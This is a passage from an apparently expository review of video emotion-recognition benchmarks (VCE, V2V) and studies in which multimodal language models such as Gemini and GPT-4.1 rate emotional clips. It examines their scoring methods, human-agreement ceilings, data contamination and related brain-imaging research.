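The big gap in the table is between models trained on VCE and models that were not. Nine untuned language models scored between 10.5% and 38.6%. Chat-UniVi scored highest, and the other eight did worse than a program that always answers "amusement". Their low scores don't necessarily mean that they knew little about feelings, because they had no way to know that these raters call so many videos amusing or that this form makes surprise a popular second choice. Today's language models are far more capable than those of 2024, so 38.6% doesn't show what an untuned model can do now.

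Trained models have improved slowly. StimuVAR beats MM-VEMA by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the 0.4-point standard error of a score near 73% on 11,046 clips. StimuVAR's score rose to 74.0% with a newer language model. Its top-1 accuracy, which counts only the panel's strongest emotion as correct, is 48.3%. So about a third of the answers that are correct under the official rule name the panel's second or third emotion.

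StimuVAR's main idea is to measure how much the picture changes from one frame to the next, find the peaks, and take more of its frames from around them. A model that samples frames at regular intervals can miss a brief event, such as a rock falling onto the road during two seconds of a twenty-second dashcam clip. On the surprise clips, StimuVAR's method raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 72.9%, a larger gain than on the test set as a whole. The improvement seems real, and it makes sense that the method would help with surprise in particular.

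But the model uses only six frames per clip. With three it still scored 69.9%, more than VideoMAE, and with twelve it did slightly worse than with six. Much of the information needed to score well on VCE is evidently visible in a few stills. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a model can follow how events unfold, as it would need to do to recognize relief.

StimuVAR also generates explanations for its predictions. To train it to do this, the researchers gave a language model a written description of each training clip and the panel's emotion, and asked for reasoning that led from the description to the emotion. The VCE raters never gave reasons, so these explanations are plausible accounts of why people might have felt that emotion. They can help identify disputable labels. For a clip of a woman exercising in a gym, the panel's label was satisfaction, but StimuVAR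 predicted admiration and gave her dedication as the reason. The researchers attributed this error to subjectivity, which seems fair.

The newest scores, from October 2026, look much lower. In *PI-MLLM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 34.3% for StimuVAR, 33.8% for their own model and 27.6% for Qwen3-Omni, the general-purpose model that theirs builds on. These are top-1 scores on new labels, so they can't go in the table above. The researchers re-annotated VCE to match their own dataset of "oddly satisfying" videos, which AI models labelled. If they labelled VCE the same way, the scores measure agreement with other AI models. Five people checked 100 of the satisfying clips and agreed well with the labels. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the final labels from two other models' reports, matched them only 32.6% of the time when it took the test itself.

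The comparison also favours StimuVAR because it was trained on VCE and the new model was not. On the satisfying videos, the new model leads instead, with 43.2% to StimuVAR's 9.1%. Training on one group's labels seems to help much less with predicting another group's labels.

Newer benchmarks use other kinds of labels. *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning* (2026) objects that datasets like VCE don't tie emotions to particular events within a video. *Video2Reaction* (2026) tests models on predicting audience reactions, and the best model scored 77% on the benchmark's own top-3 measure.

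### Ranking clips by pleasantness

V2V uses 26,670 of the VCE clips. Raters watched two clips at a time and picked one of four answers, from strongly preferring the first to strongly preferring the second. Mazeika and colleagues chose comparisons over a rating scale because people answer more consistently when they repeat a comparison than when they repeat a rating. For example, a rater may not know whether to rate a kitten video 7 or 8, but can easily rank it above a video of a car crash.

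Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pair only if at least eight agreed. This produces clean labels but discards the difficult cases. If 95% of all raters would prefer the same clip, the pair has a 93% chance of passing. The chance drops to 44% if 80% would prefer the same clip, and to 7% if 60% would. A recommender has to rank whatever clips are available, and many of those comparisons will be close calls of the kind V2V leaves out.

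The question also encouraged agreement. It asked raters "which video do you think other MTurkers would think is the most pleasant", and told them to use their own view only if they were uncertain. Raters could also imagine standing next to the camera. So V2V mostly records what people expect others to enjoy, which is semantic feeling as defined earlier. A rater who is bored by puppies but knows that most people love them should choose the puppy. Mazeika and colleagues note that agreement was much higher on pleasantness than on emotions, but the two forms also differed in whether they asked about other people's views, and the emotion form offered 27 emotions while the pleasantness form asked for a choice between two clips.

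The training set has 11,038 pairs and the test set has 3,189. A second test set has 1,758 ranked lists of three or four clips. The three sets share no clips.

Dellandréa and colleagues had already used comparisons for LIRIS-ACCEDE, but they ranked every film excerpt in the collection, including ones that are hard to tell apart. A ranking doesn't show how far apart neighbouring excerpts are, so they also collected ordinary ratings for some excerpts and used them to convert ranks into scores. V2V has no arousal comparisons and no such ratings to anchor its scale.

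Unlike LIRIS-ACCEDE, with its freely licensed films, V2V and VCE rely on the American fair-use exception to copyright and are for academic research only. (Mazeika and colleagues' table of earlier datasets lists LIRIS-ACCEDE as having 160 videos, which is the number of films. Counted in clips, VCE is about six times as large.)

### Turning comparisons into a score

Mazeika and colleagues trained their models to give each clip a single number, *f*, in the way economists assign a utility to each option a person might choose. For a pair in which raters preferred clip *j* to clip *i*, the model's probability of the right answer is

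*P*(*j* preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*f*(*j*) − *f*(*i*))),

and the training penalty is −ln *P*. If a clip of a puppy has a score of 1.2 and a clip of a near miss has −0.8, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the model had the scores the wrong way round, the penalty would be 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make these penalties small across all pairs. Because each clip has only one number, the model can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

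The formula uses only differences, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A negative score therefore means only that a clip is less pleasant than clips with higher scores, not that it is unpleasant. The size of a difference is also hard to interpret. In one of the paper's illustrations, two clips score 15.3 and −10.6, which by the formula makes the preference almost certain. But the training data included no pairs on which people were divided, and the labels don't record whether raters preferred a clip strongly or slightly, so the model had little information about what a small difference looks like.

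Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order. A list counts as correct only if the model gets the whole order right. The table shows results for STAM with 16 frames per clip.

| Extra training | Pairs | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 26.7% |
| VCE emotion labels | 63.4% | 26.8% |
| Action recognition | 86.7% | 44.6% |
| Both | 86.4% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 17% |

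Learning to recognize actions such as swimming or playing the guitar made models much better at predicting which of two clips is more pleasant, but learning which emotions clips evoke didn't help. This seems odd, because the human emotion labels predict pleasantness very well. When Mazeika and colleagues gave a simple statistical model the panel's 27 emotion scores for both clips, it picked the more pleasant one 89.6% of the time.

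The way the pairs were chosen probably explains much of this. Many pairs consist of clips that have very different emotion labels but that models trained on VCE had treated as similar. Choosing such pairs makes the human labels look especially informative, and it selects cases where training on VCE had already failed to help. On randomly chosen pairs, the emotion labels might predict less and the VCE training might add more.

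The weights in the simple model are mostly as one would expect. Mazeika and colleagues plot them in what appears to be descending order, from adoration, admiration and aesthetic appreciation to empathic pain. Boredom is next to last, below fear and horror, which is plausible for internet videos because people watch frightening clips on purpose.

They also tried predicting pleasantness from the joy score alone, which was right only 51% of the time, and concluded that the presence of positive emotions is not enough. That conclusion seems too strong, because joy is only one of a dozen or so pleasant emotions on the form, and a viewer delighted by a kitten may well tick adoration instead. Adding up all the pleasant emotions and subtracting the unpleasant ones would have been a fairer test.

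The results on lists of three show that the models are worse at finer distinctions. To order such a list, a model must get two neighbouring pairs right. A model that did this for 44.6% of the lists ordered at most about 72% of the neighbouring pairs correctly, well below the 86.7% for separate pairs. The lists are closer to what a recommender does, since it has to order hundreds of clips.

### From a pleasant clip to wellbeing

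Mazeika and colleagues say that pleasantness "serves as a measure of wellbeing". They rely on a philosophical tradition that includes Henry Sidgwick and, more recently, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in which a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Many philosophers disagree and think friendship, knowledge or getting what one wants also matter in themselves. But the inference from V2V to wellbeing is weak even if one accepts the tradition's view of wellbeing.

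On the hedonist view, only a person's pleasure over a whole life counts, but V2V covers fourteen seconds. Its ranking leaves out the later effects of watching a video, which are what made watch time a bad target. For example, a clip about the signs of a stroke is unpleasant but may save the viewer years of misery, and someone who enjoys an hour of charming animal videos at two in the morning loses an hour of sleep.

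Pleasantness also may not add up across clips. The raters compared two clips, while a recommender serves hundreds in a row, and viewers presumably enjoy the fortieth kitten video less than the first. A feed that always showed the most pleasant clip available would also leave out war reporting, a friend's bad news, and the sad films that many people value highly.

Mazeika and colleagues seem aware of this. They warn of a future like *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a population kept docile with easy pleasures, and suggest that AI systems should also aim for "emodiversity", the variety of emotions that people experience. They calculate it for each VCE clip as

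exp(−Σ *yᵢ* ln *yᵢ*),

where *yᵢ* is emotion *i*'s share of the total response. The result is 1 if the response consists of a single emotion and 5 if it is evenly divided among five. The clip with 53 points for admiration comes out at about 8.4.

A clip's emodiversity can reflect differences between viewers, but the cited psychological research links better mental health to the variety of emotions in one person's life. If thirteen people each feel a different single emotion about a clip, its emodiversity is 13, although nobody had a varied experience. A feed chosen for high emodiversity would favour clips that people disagree about, and political provocation might rank very high. Measuring variety across all the clips one person watches would be closer to the original idea.

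V2V scores could still be useful as a check on watch time. If people reliably watch a clip to the end but nearly everyone rates it as unpleasant, a platform has reason to examine why it keeps recommending that clip. Using the scores to flag such clips doesn't require assuming that a higher score is always better.

Mazeika and colleagues warn against using the annotations in products, partly because the datasets contain nothing that would let a model adjust for a viewer's culture or personality, both of which strongly affect emotional responses. A platform could also use a model that predicts which clips make people angry to find more of them. The researchers oppose using emotion prediction for addictive recommendations or persuasion, and suggest that regulation may be necessary.

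A platform could test whether pleasantness is a good target by randomly assigning some users to a feed that takes predicted pleasantness into account and others to the usual feed, then asking both groups about their mood and their lives some weeks later. If the first group watched less and felt better, that would support Mazeika and colleagues' hope far more directly than a few more points of accuracy on V2V would.

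## Multimodal language models rate the clips

The video networks that scored best on VCE had first trained on its 50,000 labelled training clips. A multimodal language model, which takes images, video or sound as well as text, can attempt a similar task from a written request alone. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (May 2025), Haruka Asanuma and colleagues had three such models rate Cowen and Keltner's 2,185 clips on the original 34 emotions. The models were two commercial products, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Molmo-7B, a small model that anyone could download.

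The prompt was to rate, from 0 to 9, the intensity of each emotion "that people might feel" on viewing the clip. The original raters had reported their own feelings, so the models' task was slightly different, closer to stating what is generally known about such scenes. That seems the right question for a model, since it doesn't depend on the model feeling anything.

Gemini received the video files. The other two models could not take video, so Asanuma and colleagues cut each clip into six equal parts and supplied the first frame of each part. In a five-second clip, the last still comes about 0.8 seconds before the end, so the stills miss anything that happens after that. Molmo received the six stills side by side in a single image.

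For most clips, the researchers averaged up to three answers. When a model refused to rate violent or sexual content, they repeated the request up to ten times and kept a valid answer if they got one. GPT-4.1 rated 2,184 clips this way and Molmo rated 1,973. They left out GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, because it had rated only 507.

### Three ways to compare the answers

The simplest measure correlates the human panel's 34 selection shares with the model's 34 scores for each clip, then averages the correlations over all clips. Correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the scores, so a model isn't penalized for keeping its scores low or close together, but it is penalized for scoring "joy" high where people chose "adoration" instead.

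The second measure avoids that problem by comparing clips with each other. If *a* and *b* are the lists of emotion scores for two clips, their dissimilarity is

1 − (Σ *aₑbₑ*) / (√Σ*aₑ*² × √Σ*bₑ*²),

where *e* runs over the emotions. The result is 0 if the two clips evoke the same emotions in the same proportions and 1 if they have none in common. Asanuma and colleagues calculated this for every pair of clips, which gave one dissimilarity matrix for the human ratings and one for each model, and then correlated the matrices. A model that consistently swapped "joy" and "adoration" would still score perfectly.

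The third measure, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, is much stricter. It takes the two matrices without any record of which row belongs to which clip, and tries to pair up the rows from the pattern of distances alone. The best pairing Γ is the one that minimizes

Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D′ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ* Γ*ⱼₗ*,

where *D* holds the human distances, *D′* holds the model's, and Γ*ᵢₖ* is non-zero if human clip *i* goes with model clip *k*.

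For example, suppose three clips show a puppy, a kitten and a spider. The human distances are 0.1 between the puppy and the kitten, 0.9 between the puppy and the spider, and 0.8 between the kitten and the spider. A model gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7. The squared differences add up to 0.02 for the correct pairing and 0.06 if the puppy and the kitten are swapped, so the method correctly matches each clip to itself. If the model instead puts the kitten slightly further from the spider than the puppy is, with distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the swapped pairing has the smaller total, and the method matches only the spider to itself.

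The exact match rate is the percentage of clips that the method pairs with themselves, which is one in three in the second case. The category match rate is a looser measure. It sorts the clips into ten groups with similar human ratings and counts a pairing as correct if both clips are in the same group. The puppy and the kitten would presumably share a group, so the category match rate would be 100%.

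### Scores on the 2017 clips

The table gives each model's results on all the clips it rated. The last column gives the results when randomly shuffled human ratings replace the model's ratings.

| Measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | Molmo-7B | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation per clip | 0.553 | 0.538 | 0.21 | about 0 |
| Correlation of matrices | 0.555 | 0.486 | 0.229 | about 0 |
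| Exact matches | 1.69% | 0.795% | 0.304% | 0.229% |
| Category matches | 54.6% | 45.8% | 20.3% | 15.6% |

GPT-4.1 came close to Gemini on the first measure although it was given only six stills. This fits the earlier finding that a few frames hold most of what a model needs to score well on VCE. Molmo did much worse. Because it does well on tests of recognizing what is in an image, Asanuma and colleagues infer that predicting feelings takes more than recognition. They may be right, but Molmo was given six small pictures combined into one image, so its low score could partly reflect trouble recognizing what they showed.

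The zero in the last column is an easy mark to beat. If the researchers had only reassigned whole sets of ratings to the wrong clips, the correlation should have stayed above zero, because some emotions are common throughout the collection and others, such as guilt and envy, are rare. The shuffle evidently mixed up the emotions too. A program that gave every clip the collection's average profile would be a tougher baseline for the per-clip measure. (It would get nowhere on the second measure, since all its clips would be identical.)

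The public file has no individual answers from which to measure human agreement, so the score a perfect model would get is unknown. A hypothetical clip gives a rough estimate. Half of all viewers would tick one emotion, 30% a second, 20% a third, 10% each of four more and 3% each of the remaining 27. If the ticks are independent, a model that knew these percentages exactly would correlate with a panel of twelve viewers at about 0.82. Gemini's 0.553 would then be about two-thirds of the achievable score.

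Gemini's exact match rate of 1.69% amounts to 37 of 2,184 clips. Asanuma and colleagues call this close to chance. It is very low, but about seven times the rate for shuffled ratings. The search may be part of the reason, because it can get stuck on a poor pairing. The researchers ran it from 10,000 random starting points for sets of about 500 clips, but from only 200 for the full collection because of the computation required. The search failed if the correct pairing has a lower total than the one it returned, which would be easy to check.

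The method can succeed with nearly as many items. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) reports an exact match rate of 26.2% between CLIP, an image model, and human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects. But two kitten clips are more alike than a hammer is to any other object. If thirty clips all evoke adoration with a little amusement, the distances between clips can't identify each one, and sampling error from having only a dozen raters per clip makes them even harder to distinguish. For emotional responses, the category match rate is probably more meaningful than the exact match rate.

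Asanuma and colleagues also looked at the 250 clips on which Gemini's per-clip correlation was highest. Exact matches rose to 18.8% and category matches to 78.8%. They acknowledge that selecting a model's best clips inevitably raises its score. Even shuffled ratings reach a matrix correlation of 0.20 on their best 250 clips when selected the same way. The selected clips differ between models, so GPT-4.1's 16.8% exact matches come from a different set.

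### Eighty emotions and four raters each

The researchers could measure human agreement on a second collection because two of its makers, who were among Asanuma's co-authors, supplied the individual ratings. Its 550 clips have sound, last 10 to 20 seconds each, and include horror, comedy, romance, action and scenes of everyday life. *Distinct dimensions of emotion in the human brain* (Koide-Majima, Nakai and Nishimoto, 2020) used the collection to study brain activity.

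Its rating procedure is almost the reverse of Cowen and Keltner's, in which raters picked emotions from a list. Each of 166 Japanese annotators received one emotion, such as "laughing", and watched the entire collection while moving a mouse to show, from 0 to 100, how well the word matched their own feelings. The computer recorded the mouse position every second. Four people rated each of the 80 emotions, which were in Japanese and included several near-synonyms and some unusual entries such as "throb" and "positive-fear".

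Annotators didn't have to choose between emotions such as fear and relief, and their ratings record strength directly. But the work was demanding. The clips run for about 2.3 hours, and 154 of the 166 annotators apparently watched them all twice, rating a different emotion each time. Anyone rating surprise on the second viewing would already have known what happens. The same few people also rated a given emotion in every clip, so if the four who rated "awe" tended to give low ratings, awe would look rare throughout.

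For the human benchmark, Asanuma and colleagues split the four raters of each emotion into two pairs, averaged each pair's ratings, and compared the two sets of averages as if each came from one person. They prompted Gemini in Japanese to rate the clips on the same scale from 0 to 100, and compared its ratings with the average of all four raters.

| Measure | Gemini with four raters | Two raters with two others |
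|---|---|---|
| Correlation per clip | 0.374 | 0.313 |
| Correlation of matrices | 0.558 | 0.859 |
| Exact matches | 2.36% | 16.36% |
| Category matches | 50.5% | 66.18% |

Gemini appears to be above human agreement on the first measure but is clearly below it on the other three. The human figures are puzzling because two groups that barely agree about single clips (0.313) have very similar matrices (0.859).

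Noise lowers the correlation for a single clip much more than the correlation between matrices. A simple collection might contain only pleasant and unpleasant clips, with 40 of the 80 emotions going with each kind. If each pair of raters had enough random error on every emotion that the two halves correlated at only 0.31 for a single clip, the matrices from the two halves would still correlate at about 0.90. This is because the distance between two clips pools all 80 emotions, so most of the error cancels. A matrix correlation of 0.859 therefore doesn't prove by itself that the raters share more than a sense of which clips are pleasant, though they surely do.

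The human figure may also be a little too high. Someone who rated both fear and horror could be in one half for fear and in the other half for horror, so that person's rating habits would affect both matrices. Asanuma and colleagues say in one place that their grouping rules out artificial inflation, but in another that overlap between the groups would increase the similarity.

### How a model can beat human agreement

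The two columns in the first row of the table aren't directly comparable, so Gemini's better result doesn't show that it outperforms people. Gemini's answers are compared with the average of four raters, while each human half is compared with the average of only two, which is noisier. Each half's own ratings are also noisy.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how reliable a longer test would be, gives a rough correction. If two panels correlate at *r*, two panels twice as large should correlate at

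2*r* / (1 + *r*) = (2 × 0.313) / (1 + 0.313) ≈ 0.48.

A second panel of four raters would correlate with the existing panel at about 0.48. A perfect predictor, one that gave the average response of all possible raters, would add no noise of its own, so its correlation with the existing panel would be √0.48, or about 0.69. Gemini's correlation of 0.374 is 54% of that.

By the same reasoning, the average of two new raters should correlate with the four-rater average used to score Gemini at √(0.313 × 0.48), or about 0.39, slightly more than Gemini scored. On single clips, Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore predicted the panel about as well as two ordinary viewers would have, and its apparent lead comes from being scored against a more reliable average.

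The correction assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. It also applies 0.313, an average over 550 clips, as if it held for each one. Because the formula is concave, variation between clips lowers the true ceiling. For example, if half the clips had a correlation of 0.10 and the other half 0.53, the average ceiling would be 0.63 instead of 0.69. And because the same four people rated a given emotion in every clip, a different four could shift all the figures at once. The ceiling of 0.69 is therefore a rough guide, and its second decimal place isn't reliable.

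For the matrices, a perfect predictor should reach at least √0.859, or 0.93, so Gemini's 0.558 is at most 60% of the ceiling, close to its 54% on the per-clip measure. Comparing each score with its own ceiling removes most of the contrast between "better than people" on one row and "much worse than people" on the next.

Ceilings also affect the comparison between the two collections. Gemini's per-clip correlation was 0.553 on the American ratings and 0.374 on the Japanese ones, and Asanuma and colleagues suggest that Gemini was more accurate on the American clips. But panels of a dozen raters would produce a higher correlation than panels of four even if Gemini recognized emotions equally well in both sets. The researchers also cite a larger effect size for the American clips, but their paper gives 3.18 for the American clips and 3.23 for the Japanese ones.

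### The sledder and the ignored high-five

The sledding near miss is a real clip, number 2130 in the 2017 collection. It was among the 25 clips on which Gemini's scores agreed least with the human ratings. Most raters reported relief, but Gemini's highest score was for amusement.

In another of the 25, a player offers a teammate a high-five and gets no response, while others in the background high-five successfully. People found it awkward, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. In the worst case from the Japanese collection, a man kisses a pregnant woman on the neck and then shoves her repeatedly against a wall. Viewers reported negative emotions, but Gemini gave high scores to "romantic" and "sexy".

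In each of these clips, a single frame suggests the wrong emotion. Gemini did best on clips where one frame is enough to show the emotion, such as a needle piercing skin, a swarm of insects, two small dogs playing, or a long-haired woman in a white dress approaching through the dark. Asanuma and colleagues conclude that Gemini relied on surface features and had trouble with context.

They describe the task as two steps, recognizing what happens and working out how a viewer would feel about it, but the experiment doesn't show which step failed. Gemini may not have detected the car, or it may have detected the near miss and predicted that people would laugh, as some do at online videos of near misses. Asking Gemini to describe the clip would help to tell these explanations apart, as would giving it a written account of the near miss and asking for the ratings again.

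The researchers also picked these few examples from the bottom of a ranking, and a clip can rank low because of its label. Several of the lowest-ranked clips would leave most people unsure what to tick. One shows tentacles on a grill, another shows birds hung upside down, and a third shows a police officer who notices that he is in somebody's selfie and leaves the frame with a bizarre move. For clips like these, a low correlation may be due as much to a dozen puzzled raters as to Gemini.

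### Intensities scored against shares

In their prompt for the 2017 clips, Asanuma and colleagues asked how strongly people would feel each emotion, but the answer key contains the proportion of raters who selected each one. They acknowledge that they treated these proportions as intensities.

The share of viewers who report an emotion and its average intensity can rank emotions in opposite orders. Suppose that ten of twelve viewers find a clip of surgery mildly interesting, at 2 out of 9, and four find it disgusting, at 8 out of 9. Interest has the larger share (0.83 against 0.33), but disgust has the higher average intensity across all twelve viewers (2.7 against 1.7). A model that correctly answered a question about intensity would rate disgust higher and lose points if scored against the shares.

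This mismatch probably reduces a model's accuracy most on clips that evoke mild, common reactions or strong, rare ones. Shares and intensities agree when nearly everyone is revolted. Some of the difference between well-predicted and badly predicted clips could therefore come from the question rather than a weakness in understanding context.

Asanuma and colleagues considered it impractical to copy the original procedure, which would have meant collecting many separate answers per clip. They could have approximated it with fewer answers by asking what percentage of viewers would select each emotion. They varied the intensity scale and the prompt format and found no substantial differences, but all of those variations apparently asked about intensity.

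The comparison may be repairable without running the models again. If the 0-to-100 averages used in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* do record strength, anyone with the models' answers could score them against those averages and see how much the correlations change.

### Public clips and public ratings

Memorization could also have helped the models. The clips and ratings had been public for years when Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 came out, and their makers don't disclose what they trained on. Researchers call this problem data contamination. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a chief concern whenever a model's training data are unknown. The paper is about ratings of words, such as how familiar a word is, and it recommends models with fully public training data where these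 are accurate enough.

Contamination happens with other psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions and how they were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Recalling the clip ratings would be harder than recalling a questionnaire, which is a short text that thousands of web pages repeat. The ratings are a large table of decimals with a number for each clip, and to use it, a model would have to recognize a video and connect it with the right row. A model could more plausibly have learned how people react to a particular video from the titles and comments that circulated with it, even if it never saw Cowen and Keltner's table. Gemini's failure on the sledding clip is mild evidence that it didn't memorize the whole table,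 but it could still have memorized the ratings for other clips.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using ratings that have never been public. Suominen (2026) did this in a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*. The thesis used Cowen and Keltner's 34 emotions and 14 scales but different clips, 234 excerpts of about ten seconds, mostly from Hollywood films, and another 120 silent ones. Ten people rated every clip on each item from 1 to 9. The model, GPT-4.1, was asked the same question as the people, "To what extent this makes you feel [emotion]?", so the human and model ratings were both intensities. Suominen collected the model's answers in May 2025, using eight stills per clip and a transcript of any speech, and averaged ten answers.

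For each emotion, Suominen correlated GPT-4.1's ratings with the human average across the clips. The median correlation was 0.65 for the first set and 0.79 for the second. Correlations in the first set ranged from 0.20 for entrancement to 0.88 for empathic pain. Agreement among the human raters followed a similar pattern and was also highest for empathic pain.

GPT-4.1 can't have memorized these ratings, so it must be predicting reported feelings rather than recalling them. The control is incomplete, though, because the films' plots, scripts and reviews are all over the web. A model that recognizes a scene from a horror film may base its ratings on what audiences have written about it.

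Suominen concludes that GPT-4.1 predicted the average rating better than single observers did, and agreed with it more closely than two groups of five people agreed with each other. The second comparison has the same flaw as the one Gemini appeared to win. GPT-4.1 was compared with the average of ten people, while each group of five was compared with only five others. The two groups correlated at 0.62 in the first set and 0.79 in the second. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five new people would correlate with the average of ten at about 0.69 and 0.84, slightly higher than GPT-4.1 in both sets. GPT-4.1 did about as well as three or four new raters would. That is still useful to a researcher who can't afford a large panel, and it is better than Gemini's result on the Japanese clips, which was equivalent to two raters.

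### Scores from 2026

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 are old models as of December 2026, and no scores seem to have been published for a 2026 model on the same clips. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (September 2025) used 2,180 of the clips, but for judgments of which clip is the odd one out. It is therefore unknown whether a current model would still rate the sledder clip as amusing.

Tests on other material don't show a simple upward trend. In January 2026, Suominen ran xAI's Grok 4.1 on the two sets of film clips. Its overall correlation with the human ratings was 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.71 and 0.77 for the older GPT-4.1. (These figures pool all 48 items, so they are not comparable with the medians above.)

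*Visual Affect Analysis* (February 2026) tested how well models predict viewers' responses to still pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average correlation with those responses on all three picture sets, between 0.80 and 0.88. On one set, however, its correlation for amusement was only 0.65, the lowest of the seven models tested, compared with a human ceiling of 0.94. People agree closely about which pictures are funny, so noisy labels can't explain much of that gap.

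The way researchers collect a model's answer can also change the result. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated faces on which models had seemed no better than guessing. The benchmark's prompt had required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Without that requirement, agreement with the experts rose to 0.15, compared with an average of 0.20 between pairs of experts. Reading the ratings in a way that doesn't rely on the written answer moved a model from below expert agreement to above it.

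Asanuma and colleagues also used written answers, in whole numbers from 0 to 9 for the 2017 clips. A model that assigns similar probabilities to 2 and 3 has to write one of them, and averaging three attempts recovers only part of the lost information. Conde and colleagues describe a more precise method, which weights each possible number by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model assigns 60% to 2 and 40% to 3, its rating is 2.4. Each clip is rated on 34 emotions, most of them at or near zero, so differences this small could noticeably change a correlation.

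## Brain recordings as a second standard for the clips

Scoring a model against the clip ratings can't reveal errors in the ratings. If raters tick "awe" for a waterfall because they know that waterfalls inspire awe, a model that predicts "awe" is marked correct whether or not anybody felt it. Psychologists would like a check that doesn't depend on words, and brain scans are an obvious candidate because the person being scanned only has to watch.

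### What a scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the oxygen level of the blood in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. This level changes a few seconds after nerve cells become more active. In the main recordings of the 2017 clips, the scanner covered the whole brain every two seconds. The researchers shifted the data by four seconds to allow for the delay, then averaged the two or three images that a five-second clip produces. A viewer's fear at the sledding clip and the relief that follows are therefore averaged together.

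Scans also come without labels. To find the pattern for relief, researchers have to look for what recordings share when somebody reported relief, or when the experimenters intended to evoke it. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari and colleagues object that this search takes the labels for granted. They point out that the published brain patterns for an emotion such as fear differ from study to study. This may be because the studies were small and used different methods, or because instances of fear really differ, since a frightened person may run, freeze or attack. They also trained a neural network on scans of 16 people who listened to 180 scenarios meant to evoke happiness, sadness or fear. It named the intended emotion 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

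Pooling many studies gives a clearer signal. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* combined 148 studies with 2,159 participants and identified with 66% accuracy which of five emotions a study had evoked. No emotion was confined to a single brain region. But a study's result averages over its participants, so this accuracy doesn't apply to one person watching one clip.

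Brain scans can show whether two clips produce similar activity, and in which parts of the brain, but researchers can't label that activity "relief" unless someone has first reported relief.

### EmoNet and the visual cortex

In 2019 the neuroscientists Philip Kragel, Tor Wager and colleagues retrained AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing objects, on stills from Cowen and Keltner's clips. The new network, EmoNet, sorts a picture into one of 20 emotion categories. According to CU Boulder's *A computer system that knows how you feel* (2019), it identified 11 of the categories accurately and consistently when the researchers tested it on 25,000 images. It did best on craving and sexual desire, with over 95% accuracy, and had more trouble with confusion, awe and surprise.

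Some of EmoNet's answers suggest that it had learned what pictures in each category tend to look like, which is often enough to choose the right category. It labeled a black screen "anxiety" and plain red "craving". It labeled puppies as amusement, or as romance if there were two. It could also sort short film excerpts into romantic comedies, action films and horror films with 75% accuracy.

The researchers then scanned 18 people's brains while they looked at 112 pictures for four seconds each, and compared the brain activity with the activity of EmoNet's internal units. The two corresponded in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, which handles vision. According to CU Boulder, Wager concludes that the brain starts recognizing and categorizing emotions very early, rather than leaving this to other regions later.

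EmoNet and the occipital lobe would also match if both were responding to how the pictures look. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging*, a review of brain studies that use films and similar material, notes that the brain can process a dog or a house without reference to emotion, but that such objects often carry emotional connotations. A network can pick up these connotations without being trained on emotions. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* examined a network trained only to name objects and found units in every layer that responded selectively to emotional pictures, but found none in the same network with random weights.

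*Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* reports some evidence that visual areas respond to the emotional value of a scene as well as its content. But its participants judged how pleasant and arousing the pictures were, and the study was not designed to explore the feelings the pictures provoked.

### Five people and 2,181 clips

Horikawa and colleagues (2020) recorded the brain activity of five people in a scanner as they watched the whole collection without sound. The researchers then compared how well the 34 emotion categories and the 14 affective scales predicted that activity. The ratings came from Cowen and Keltner's American raters, not from the people in the scanner. Most later work on the clips uses these brain recordings.

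In one test, the researchers fitted a linear model to predict each emotion's score from brain activity, then applied it to clips left out of the fitting. For each clip, they checked whether the predicted scores correlated better with that clip's real ratings than with another clip's, which would happen half the time by chance. In the second test, they predicted brain activity from the ratings and again tried to identify the clip.

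| Ratings used | Clip identified from activity | Clip identified from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 34 categories | 81.9% | 76.1% |
| 14 categories chosen at random | 75.4% | not reported |
| 14 scales | 68.7% | 67.9% |

The middle row controls for the larger number of categories. Cutting the categories to 14 removed about half of their advantage in the first test. In the second test, the categories reliably predicted 73% more voxels than the scales did, and adding the scales to the categories raised the number of voxels by only 1.8%. The categories did better than the scales in 368 of 370 brain regions. The researchers could reliably predict every category from brain activity except envy, contempt and guilt, which is consistent with the small number of clips that evoke them.

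These results agree with Cowen and Keltner's finding that categories capture more than scales, though they don't settle the dispute over the number of dimensions. Part of the categories' advantage may come from what the clips show rather than the feelings they evoke. Much of the brain responds to what is on the screen, and category ratings partly describe that. A clip with a high score for craving probably shows food, and one with a high score for adoration probably shows a baby or a kitten, whereas a clip with high valence could show almost anything pleasant.

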